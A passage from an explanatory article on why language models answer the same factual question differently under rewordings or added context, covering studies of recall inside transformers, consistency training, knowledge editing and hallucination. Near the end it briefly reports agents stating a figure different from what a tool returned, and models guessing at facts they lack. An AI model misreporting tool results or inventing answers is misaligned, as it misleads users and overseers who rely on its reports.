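Another option is to answer every paraphrase separately and take a vote. In the study, the majority result for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA is 38.4%, barely different from the original accuracy, but this is a majority of the labels. A working system doesn't know which answers are correct, so it would have to vote on the answers themselves, which can give a different result. In the invented example, two of the four answers about Conti are wrong, but Florence would win with two votes because Rome and Naples get one each. Such a vote should usually make answers steadier,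 though it requires several runs per question. It can't guarantee the same answer for every phrasing, because two users' questions may produce different paraphrases and therefore different winners.

### Training a model to be consistent

Training can work on the disagreement directly. Elazar and colleagues continued training BERT-base with a penalty for every pair of templates whose probabilities differed. If Qₙ and Qₘ are the model's probabilities over the possible answers under two templates, the penalty for that pair is

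KL(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ‖Qₙ)

where KL, the KL divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The researchers added this penalty to BERT's usual training objective, which rewards filling blanks correctly. After training on three relations, consistency on 25 others rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the usual objective, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy collapsed to 16.9%, because nothing in the penalty itself favours the right answer. The improved model also did no better than the original on a separate test of paraphrased reading questions.

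Yu and colleagues took a simpler approach with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on hard rewordings of SimpleQuestions, each paired with the right answer. They then had other models write eight new rewordings of each test question and kept those that preserved the meaning. With DeepSeek-V3 as the writer, the results were:

| Test | Average accuracy | Any paraphrase | All paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
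| SimpleQuestions, before | 21.6% | 42.0% | 5.7% |
| SimpleQuestions, after | 26.3% | 36.0% | 18.3% |
| PopQA, before | 15.9% | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| PopQA, after | 17.9% | 24.5% | 10.6% |

After the training, the model answered many more questions correctly in every wording, though slightly fewer in at least one. The smaller gain on PopQA, a set of factual questions not used in the training, is the better guide to how well the effect carries over. Of the PopQA questions that the model answered correctly in at least one wording, it answered 23% correctly in every wording before the training and 43% afterwards. For more than half of these questions, a correct answer therefore still depended on the wording.

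## Why can a model store a fact and still miss it under some wordings?

A model's weights don't change with the wording of a question. If a model answers one wording correctly and another wrongly, and the right answer wasn't a guess or hinted at in the prompt, then the weights held the fact and the model failed to recall it under the second wording. Researchers have looked for the cause by examining the inside of models and by questioning them.

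### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token in the prompt, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the token's internal state, and every layer adds to it. The first part of a layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second part, the feed-forward layer, then processes each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's state into logits for the next token.

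Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise earlier research as a three-stage account of recall. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the stages are:

1. Early attention layers gather the pieces of the name at its last token, so that the state at "Merkel" represents the whole person.
2. Feed-forward layers add facts that the weights associate with her, including her language, to that state.
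3. The state at the final token, "is", carries the information that the prompt asks for a mother tongue. Attention uses it to pick out the language from the state at "Merkel", and this raises the logit of "German".

The second stage, recalling facts about a subject, depends on the first, recognising the subject. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealised case in which the model's state at the token "Jordan" contains a pattern for Michael Jordan, and the weights attached to this pattern add the associated facts whenever it is active. A prompt that names him in an unusual way may activate the pattern only weakly, so less of the associated information reaches the answer.

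Replacing an entity's name with a picture can stop a model from recalling facts this way. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared language models with versions built on them that also accept images. The text models recalled facts using early feed-forward layers at the tokens of the name. Those early layers did not play this role when the image versions had to recognise the entity in a picture.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

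Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an influential account of what happens in the feed-forward layers. Leaving out a constant, such a layer computes

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the token's state, and the weights contain thousands of vector pairs, each made up of a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The product x · kᵢ measures how well the state matches a key, and f sets negative matches to zero. The layer multiplies each value by the strength of its match and adds up the results, so its output mixes every value whose key matches to some degree, unlike a database, which returns only the record whose key matches exactly.

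To see how wording can change the result, suppose a model has two keys and a state of only two numbers. The first key, (1, 0), has a value that raises the logit of "Florence". The second, (0, 1), has a value that raises the logit of "Rome".

| Wording | State | Added to "Florence" | Added to "Rome" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where was Conti born? | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Conti was a native of which city? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

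The keys and values are identical in both rows, yet greedy decoding gives Florence for the first wording and Rome for the second. Geva and colleagues use "keys" to mean fixed patterns in the weights. A database key comes from the request, so its counterpart here is x, which the model computes from all the words of the prompt. Two wordings produce the same x only by coincidence, so whether they get the same answer depends on how close their values of x are.

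Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and showing people the 25 training passages that best matched each one. People found a recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial; one key, for example, responded to passages that ended in the word "substitutes". The upper layers had more keys that responded to a topic, such as television shows, even when the passages had little wording in common. The model therefore partly abstracts from wording in its upper layers, but it starts from states that depend on the exact words.

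A single key rarely determines the answer. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the highest-scoring token in a layer's combined output was not the highest-scoring token for any individual value.

### Do different wordings use the same memories?

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the idea that individual keys have recognisable meanings. It finds them almost as easy to interpret as the features that researchers train a separate network to extract. There is less support for the idea that each fact is stored in a particular place.

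Hochman and colleagues tested the three-stage account on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 prompts per model that the model answered correctly. For example, they replaced the model's internal states at "Angela Merkel" in some layers with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which fits the account. But producing the fact usually took several layers, often with gaps between them, and Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". In over 80% of cases, a second set of layers could also produce the fact, though they don't know whether the models use this second set in normal operation.

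Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, compared rewordings using the ParaRel templates, the same ones that had revealed BERT's inconsistency. For each wording, they looked for the "knowledge neurons" that contributed most to the answer, where a neuron is one key together with its value. They then calculated, for each fact, what share of all the neurons found had appeared for more than one wording. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts had inconsistent neurons under all three search methods used, and the average share for these facts was only 3%. The cutoff was generous, since even the facts counted as consistent had an average share below 20%.

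The researchers then erased the neurons they had found for one wording. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the erasure scored 0.34 on that wording and only 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score on the others to 0.40, but roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons belong to the query rather than the fact.

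Methods for locating neurons are imprecise, so some of the mismatch may be error. Different neurons can also lead to the same answer, as the second routes in Llama and Qwen did. The 77% therefore doesn't measure how often rewording changes an answer. It does suggest that two wordings often reach a fact through different parts of the weights, and one route can be weaker than the other.

The wording of the relation can make a difference in the model's earliest layers. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, an old model, mainly carried information about which relation the prompt expressed. Word order may matter too. According to research reviewed by Hochman and colleagues, when the relation comes after the name, as in "Alan Turing was born in", the model can also recall the fact at the relation's tokens, using deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues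 compared the two orders themselves and found no strong trend, but few of their prompts put the relation last.

### Memorising a sentence and recalling a fact

Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model that has memorised a statement can retrieve it from a paraphrase. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small relative of BERT, on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O". A model could do well on these by linking each person to a single place and ignoring the rest of the sentence, so they added 100,000 control facts about where the same people died. A model that has learned that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton has to use the verb to choose the right place.

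RoBERTa-base memorised 98% of the 200,000 statements. Heinzerling and Inui then asked for the birthplaces in other forms, without any further training:

| Form of the query | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| "S was born in O", as memorised | 98% |
| With an ellipsis added | 95% |
| With an exclamation mark added | about 90% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| As a question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Other forms, including some with brackets or a misleading "died" | 3% to 13% |

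Accuracy was lower for queries whose internal state in the model was further from its state for the memorised sentence (correlation −0.68). This is consistent with the model finding a fact by matching states.

The facts were still in the weights. After further training on at most 500 statements in a new form, the model reached 90% accuracy over all 100,000 birthplaces in that form. Those examples can't have taught it the other 99,500 birthplaces, so they must have taught it how to retrieve them. RoBERTa's original training on ordinary text also helped. A copy without that training reached only 1% to 4% accuracy on the least similar forms, even after 500 examples.

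The model saw each birthplace in only one form, while ordinary training text repeats well-known facts in many forms. "S is from O" is also a loose paraphrase, since people can be from somewhere they weren't born. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots.

### Ten questions about every fact

For newer models, the best evidence comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the group Friends Again. The ten questions were:

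- two encoding tests, which gave the model the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the bassist;
- two direct questions without the article, in different wordings, which asked for the bassist;
- two reversed questions, also in different wordings, which named Paterson and asked for the band;
- multiple-choice versions of the direct and reversed questions.

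The researchers asked 13 models every question eight times at temperature 1, with and without thinking, their term for reasoning before the answer. A second model graded the responses. The tested model passed a question if more than half of its gradable responses were correct.

Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding tests without thinking, and as known only if the model passed all four direct and reversed questions. One success under training-like conditions is evidence that the fact is in the weights, but they set a stricter standard for knowledge because someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded.

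| Model | Encoded | Of all facts: encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

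Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without thinking. The large models failed mostly on facts they had encoded, while the smallest model failed mostly on facts it hadn't.

The gap partly follows from the two standards. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the article, and each result was independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. These figures are close to the real ones, although the article makes no difference in this imaginary model. The standards don't explain the whole gap, however, because the real failures followed a pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It knew 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but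 only 63.3% in the second. Facts from popular pages probably appear in more forms in the training text, which would give a model more ways to reach them, though page visits are only a rough proxy for this.

The 25–33% includes failures on reversed questions, so it doesn't measure rewording either. The larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40–50% of the facts they did not know, and failed in both directions for another 15–30%. GPT-5's results on the direct questions are a better guide to the effect of taking away the article. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so it missed about 17% without any reversal.

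The paper concludes that phrasing is "not a factor", but its tests show only that conversational wording isn't harder in general. It compared success rates on questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with success rates on more conversational versions, and none of its 104 tests found a significant difference. Overall rates can stay steady while individual answers change, as happened with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

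### The reversal curse

A model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. Berglund and colleagues documented this in a 2024 paper and called it the reversal curse. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers where the band Oasis played its first show (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first show there.

A database can use a single record linking Oasis to the Boardwalk to answer questions in either direction, because a program can search for the subject as easily as for the object. In a transformer, when the question contains the word "Oasis", feed-forward layers can add facts about Oasis to the model's internal state. The reversed question contains "Boardwalk" and "band" instead, so the model builds its state from those words, and the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk doesn't help unless the weights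 also contain a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when the questions were reversed, about nine percentage points less than when they were direct. The difference disappeared with multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models scored higher on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

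When a multiple-choice question lists Oasis as an option, the model can start from Oasis and use the forward link to the Boardwalk. A correct answer therefore shows that the weights contain the fact, but not that they contain a backward link from the Boardwalk to Oasis that the model failed to use.

### Could the encoding test be rewarding guesses?

The encoding tests gave models about 100 words of the article, which may contain clues. If a passage about a Scottish band helps a model guess the bassist's name, one correct answer doesn't prove that the fact was in the weights.

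Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were meant to be hard to guess, checked that the passage didn't contain the answer, and turned thinking off to make it harder for the model to work the answer out from other facts. When they raised the pass mark from half of the responses to 99%, nearly all facts still counted as encoded in the frontier models, and a model that was guessing would be unlikely to make the same correct guess eight times.

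Gemma 3 1B received the same passages and passed for only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal most answers. However, a large model can infer more from a clue because it has stored more information about the surrounding subject. A stricter control would use similar passages about events after the model's training ended. If the model failed on those, clues could not explain its success on the older facts.

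A model may also have memorised the article's sentence and be able to complete it without being able to use the fact in any other way. The fact would still meet the definition of "encoded", because the information would be in the weights. RoBERTa-base was in a similar position when it could complete 98% of its sentences but answered only 32% of the matching questions. The 95–98% of facts counted as encoded should therefore not be read as the share of questions that a better search of the weights would answer.

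### Right answers that never come out

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for encoded facts without giving the model any article. The researchers asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, adding the correct answer if it was missing. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether a proposed answer to a question is right.

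One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and it never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of BMW and every other wrong answer.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it. Excluding questions where the model generated the right answer in another form lowers the figure to 7.2%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about 5% of the time, so these answers were probably rarer still, and asking the same question again would almost never produce them.

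The probe is given the correct answer, as in a multiple-choice test, and recognising an answer is easier than producing it. The probe could also rank the right answer first by chance, particularly if there were few wrong answers to rank it against. The researchers reduced this risk by using the model's own wrong answers, which tend to be plausible, and by training the probe on other questions. But they used only one wording per question, so the model might have given some of these answers if the question had been worded differently.

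### Why thinking helps

In the Calderon study, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the thinking-optimised models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two. It can help even when a question requires no reasoning, such as recalling the name of a bassist, because every token the model writes affects its later states and so gives it another chance to reach the fact.

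In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) separated two effects of reasoning. To test the first, extra computation, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler. Since the filler contained no information, the gain must have come from the extra computation. Writing the sentence once helped less, and adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

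The second effect depends on the content of the reasoning. With reasoning off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the list into the prompt without the tenth king, and the model still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across the test questions, facts from the model's reasoning also helped much more than filler, even after the researchers removed statements that gave the answer away.

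Reasoning models don't make full use of reasoning to recall facts on their own. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that these models recalled more facts when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall.

False facts in a model's reasoning can lead it to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Different wordings can prompt a model to write down different facts, which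 may be why reasoning made Qwen3-32B's answers to reworded SimpleQA questions less consistent.

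## Why is a repeatable model still not a lookup table?

Different wordings of a question can make a model use different computations to retrieve the same stored fact, and some of those computations fail. Removing rounding noise doesn't fix the failures, because it makes every computation repeatable, including the ones that fail.

With bitwise determinism and a fixed model, an answer depends only on the prompt and the settings. If the settings stay the same, then

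answer = g(q)

where q is the exact text the model receives, including any hidden instructions. A lookup must also satisfy a second condition:

g(q) = g(q′) whenever k(q) = k(q′)

Here k(q) is the key that the prompt picks out, such as (Conti, born in). Any two prompts that ask for the same fact must get the same answer.

Suppose somebody puts three questions to a repeatable model 100 times each:

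| Wording | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Where was Francesco Bartolomeo Conti born? | Florence, 100 times |
| What is Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace? | Florence, 100 times |
| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was a native of which city? | Rome, 100 times |

Run-to-run stability is perfect for every wording, but only one of the three pairs of wordings gets matching answers, so paraphrase consistency is 33%. Repeating the third question would never reveal this inconsistency. If the model answered "Rome" to all three, it would satisfy the condition for these wordings but be wrong every time.

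A repeatable model is a lookup table in one sense, because somebody could in principle run every possible prompt and save the replies. But the table would have one entry per prompt instead of one per fact. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Correcting the entry for the third wording would leave every other entry about Conti unchanged.

An engineer can make a model repeatable for all prompts at once by fixing the order of addition. No comparable step makes the model give the same answer to every wording of a question, so a tester has to try wordings one by one, and success on 50 of them does not guarantee success on the next.

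Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument formally in *An Explicit World Model Based on Data-First Ontology*. They write that in a system with an explicit database, two equivalent phrasings translate into the same operation and so get the same result. A language model calculates its probabilities directly from each phrasing, so the probabilities can differ. Their argument shows where a guarantee of consistent answers would have to come from, but it assumes that the translator produces the same operation for both phrasings, which is the hard part.

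### One prompt with several uses

A prompt might read, "My guidebook calls Conti a Roman composer. In one word, where was he born?" The question is about a birthplace, and the first sentence shows who "he" is. "In one word" sets the style of the answer, and "Roman" suggests what answer the user expects.

A database would handle these separately. The query would contain only the key, without the guidebook's opinion, and another program would format the result. A transformer instead combines information from the whole prompt in the internal state that produces the next token. It doesn't have to extract the key (Conti, born in) and discard the rest. In this prompt-dependent interpretation, the model works out the question and produces the answer in one computation.

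The design is useful because it lets a model resolve what "he" refers to and give a one-word answer when asked, without special programming. But it also lets words that should affect only the style, or that merely hint at an answer, change which fact the model gives.

### Do stable answers survive a change of context?

Two studies from 2026 took questions that a model answered consistently and then changed the surrounding text. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 runs at temperature 0.7. Before each question, they inserted an invented conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but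 switched to Jacob Palis after the other agents named him.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the set-up. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether facts are more robust when the model also knows related facts. They wrote about eight related questions for each fact and calculated a score:

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same rates for the related questions. If a model always gets the original right but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 0.6.

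When all the other agents gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell to 62% for low-scoring facts and 81% for high-scoring ones. Three other open models also kept more of their accuracy on high-scoring facts. The high-scoring facts tended to be better known, which may explain part of the difference. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes made the results worse.

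Following a unanimous group isn't always a fault, since a model that never accepted information from its prompt couldn't use a document newer than its training. In a fairer test of context independence, the other agents made only true statements about somebody else, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer was Newton. Accuracy still fell sharply on low-scoring facts as the number of these statements grew, but it stayed fairly stable on high-scoring facts.

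Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, used a much gentler change, adding a single sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they wrote that artists can release an EP in any year. The added sentence doesn't help with the question or change the correct answer. Leaving the question intact also avoids rewordings that accidentally change its meaning.

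They sampled 30 answers with the original prompt and 30 with added sentences, then compared the two sets using a consistency score, which is 1 when the distributions match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Even the strongest of the 16 main models were not perfectly stable. In a check on statistics questions, the added sentences did not consistently raise or lower accuracy, so they did not simply mislead the models.

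On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, the new score predicted correctness with a calibration error of 0.17, compared with 0.39 for agreement between identical runs. It was only slightly better at ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one, doing so 82% of the time instead of 79%. Some wrong answers were as stable under new contexts as they were under repetition.

The main models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and both studies sampled the models' answers, so neither gives a rate for a current model with bitwise determinism. But they show that agreement over 30 identical runs is weak evidence that an answer will stay the same when the surrounding text changes.

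Training can reduce the problem. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 new facts while training it to give the same probabilities with and without surrounding text. It then answered 60.6% correctly under interference, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% for two ordinary training methods. Its accuracy in isolation was 93.0%, so interference still reduced accuracy by about a third.

### Can one fact change without disturbing others?

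A curator can correct Conti's birthplace in a database by changing one record, but correcting it in a model requires further training or direct changes to the weights. Li and colleagues argue that such a correction can't be guaranteed to affect only that fact, because the weights can't be divided into independent parts, one for each fact. Their argument is about existing models and doesn't prove that no network could have such parts.

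Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, measured the side effects of training a model to give a false answer to a factual question, such as Lyon for the capital of France. Each update used 150 questions about the false answer and 500 others meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. The researchers then tested the model on facts one to five links away, where two facts are linked if they share an entity. They counted only facts that the model had answered correctly before the update, and they used greedy decoding and identical wording before and after.

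| Model | Correct answers checked | Share that became wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40,587 | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31,948 | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28,267 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38,177 | 52% |

A few of these facts might need to change because they follow from the new one, but that is unlikely to explain so many errors as far as five links away. Similar names don't explain the errors either, since about 90% of the pairs had quite different names and still showed error rates of around 35%. Errors were especially common in facts whose answers appear in many other facts.

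Some of the damage may come from training in general rather than from the particular fact, because the 500 protective questions also changed the weights. The damage also varies widely between test sets. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemma 100 updates at once from one public test set, 9% of its correct answers to unrelated questions became wrong, compared with 77% for another test set. Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers to 100 prompts about popular facts reduced these figures to 6% and 56%.

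More targeted methods locate the weights that seem to hold a fact and edit only those. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) found that these methods gradually got worse as the number of edited facts grew, because their errors accumulated. Even AlphaEdit, which is designed to limit its changes to directions that don't affect other knowledge, reduced the model's performance on a general test.

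Deleting knowledge has similar effects. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for making a model forget biology topics. All eight reduced accuracy on neighbouring topics, with the largest losses closest to the target. For example, removing knowledge of virology may make a model less accurate about allergies.

Checking other answers can also miss a change in how the model chooses between sources. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that editing a thousand facts altered how a model weighed its memory against a supplied document, even for unedited facts. The model remained just as good at multiple-choice reasoning but became much worse at recognising when to rely on the document.

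### What happens when the fact is missing?

*PhantomBench* tests how language models respond to questions about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 62,000 plausible terms and names from pieces of real ones, such as "Octave of Florian" for a holiday, and kept only those that never appeared in a text collection of over two trillion tokens. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated.

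A store with no record of the thing would report a miss for every question. The models' behavior depended on which question came first to hand for the user. The table shows how often they treated the invented concept as real:

| Model | Invented terms: does it exist? | Invented terms: what does it mean? | Invented names: does it exist? | Invented names: what does it refer to? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
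| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |

Asking what a term means presupposes that it exists, and the models often answered as if it did. Some of these answers are defensible. For example, the term "levamisole dermatitis" is invented, but levamisole is a real drug, so a reader could reasonably take the phrase to mean a skin inflammation that it causes. Jung and Gonen count any such explanation as a hallucination. A made-up date is harder to defend, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to decline 33% of the questions about when an invented event or other named thing began.

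They also noticed that web search often helps a model decline to answer, probably because the search finds nothing. In that case, the "not found" result comes from the search index, which is separate from the model.

Many newer models still guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, compared how models responded to such questions. Most of the open comparison models and two of the three frontier models nearly always guessed. The Jais 3 models mostly said they didn't know, so developers can train models to do this.

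How often a model declines to answer depends on more than how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the right entity in 38.8% of their responses. Llama gave a wrong description in 30% and declined in about 31%, while Gemma gave a wrong description in 59% and declined in less than 3%. Whether a database query finds an answer depends only on the database's contents, but in these models a separate tendency to answer or decline matters at least as much as what they know.

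Declining more often has a drawback too. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions in the same test, and a user can't tell whether such a model lacks the fact or is being too cautious. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can also reproduce familiar human misconceptions. Those wrong answers come from something false held in the weights, rather than from guessing when no answer is stored.

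### Weights as a view of the training data

The database term "materialized view" describes a model's weights fairly well. It means a result that a database computes from its underlying tables and saves so that it doesn't have to repeat the work. For instance, a library might save a table of each composer's birthplace and number of works, and recompute it when the catalogue changes.

Kim and Ailamaki (2026), in *Confining Nondeterminism*, compare a model's weights to a materialized view of the training data. But this view is lossy, stays frozen until the next training, and has "no per-fact addressability, no delete, and no lineage". Addressability would let someone open the entry for Conti's birthplace. Lineage would show which documents led the model to answer "Rome". Without either, a curator who corrects the source text cannot find and refresh the part of the weights that came from it.

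An ordinary database view contains only what its query computed, but a language model can combine what it learned to give answers that no document states, which is part of what makes it valuable. This blending also makes single facts hard to isolate. Kim and Ailamaki conclude that a system should keep anything it relies on in a versioned record outside the weights. Their paper presents a design, and they have left its prototype results for a later version.

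### But shouldn't context matter?

The right answer to "Who is the president?" depends on the country, the date, and perhaps whether the conversation is about a state or a chess club, so a system that ignored context could not answer it reliably.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. In arithmetic, 2 + 6 is 8 wherever it appears, but in a computer program, the value of x depends on an earlier line such as x = 2. Pronouns and titles like "the president" also depend on context, so questions that use them lack this property.

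Merrill and colleagues proved that, for strongly transparent languages, a system can work out which expressions are equivalent by asking a finite number of questions about equality. They also constructed languages without this property for which no finite number is enough. These results show why context makes the problem harder, though Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have settled what language models can learn from ordinary text.

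Context independence allows for ambiguous questions, because context may help determine the key. Once the key is (France, president, 2026), an unrelated remark about chess must not change the answer. Xu and colleagues removed ambiguity before their tests by rewriting questions like "Who is the CEO?" to name the company and the year. The question about Rosalía was also complete without the sentence in front of it. Ambiguity therefore does not explain the shifts in answers in these studies.

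Some text is harder to classify. A pasted news report that the president has resigned might count as an update to the store, while a pasted chapter of a novel in which the president resigns might mean that the user is asking about the novel. A lookup system has to classify each piece of text as changing the key, the contents or neither. A language model can answer without making that classification explicit, so an outsider can't check how it treated the text.

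### Is high consistency enough?

For many purposes, a repeatable model can serve as a lookup table. People use reference books that contain errors, and a model that gives the same answer to 99% of the wordings of a question is good enough to settle a pub quiz. The model may also answer questions that no database has a record for.

Small error rates add up when many parts of a process need the same fact. If a process asks the model for a fact at 20 steps, with different wording each time, and each step independently gets the standard answer 99% of the time, all 20 get it only 82% of the time. The failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly over all facts, so a model with a high average can still be much less reliable on obscure ones. And a rate measured on one set of wordings and contexts may not hold after a developer rewrites the system prompt.

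Whether 99% is enough therefore depends on how much harm a disagreement would do and whether anyone would notice it. A guarantee is worth having when an unnoticed disagreement would do serious harm.

### A database needs an interpreter too

The most serious objection is that every system that accepts ordinary language must interpret it. A database can't answer "Conti was a native of which city?" until something, now usually a language model, turns the sentence into a query. Adding a database therefore seems only to move the problem to that step.

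Using a separate interpreter does move the problem, but it also makes errors easier to trace. Suppose the interpreter turns the first two questions about Conti into (Conti, place of birth) and the third into (Conti, place of residence). The third answer will still differ, but anyone who reads the log can see why. With a single model, the log contains only the prompt and "Rome", so readers can't tell whether the model misunderstood the question or recalled the wrong city.

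A visible key is also easier to test. A tester can write 1,000 questions, label each with its proper key and count how often the interpreter chooses it, without knowing anyone's birthplace. Software can reject a key whose relation is not on the approved list. If two people share a name, the software can ask the user which one they mean. Once the key is right, rewording the question can't affect the retrieval, because the database receives only the key.

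Kim and Ailamaki recommend this division for AI agents, with the model writing the plan and deterministic software carrying it out. They compare the model to a query optimizer, the part of a database that chooses how to run a query. When an optimizer chooses badly, the query returns the same answer more slowly. The comparison is too favorable for factual questions, because an interpreter that chooses the wrong key retrieves the wrong fact, and may do so as repeatably as a model answering from its weights.

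Separation can't repair a false record either, and it helps little with questions that have no clear key, such as whether Conti was an important composer. The last step can also fail if a language model writes the reply. Kim and Ailamaki note that an agent may run a tool and then report a different figure from the one the tool returned, because nothing forces the two to match. For a birthplace, software can avoid this by copying the city directly from the record into the reply.

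## Can facts held in a model's weights or prompt have fixed addresses?

Some researchers have tried to build database-like addresses into the network itself, and others have tested whether a model can look up facts in its prompt. What each design uses as the key mostly determines how close it comes to a lookup.

### Adding facts into one matrix

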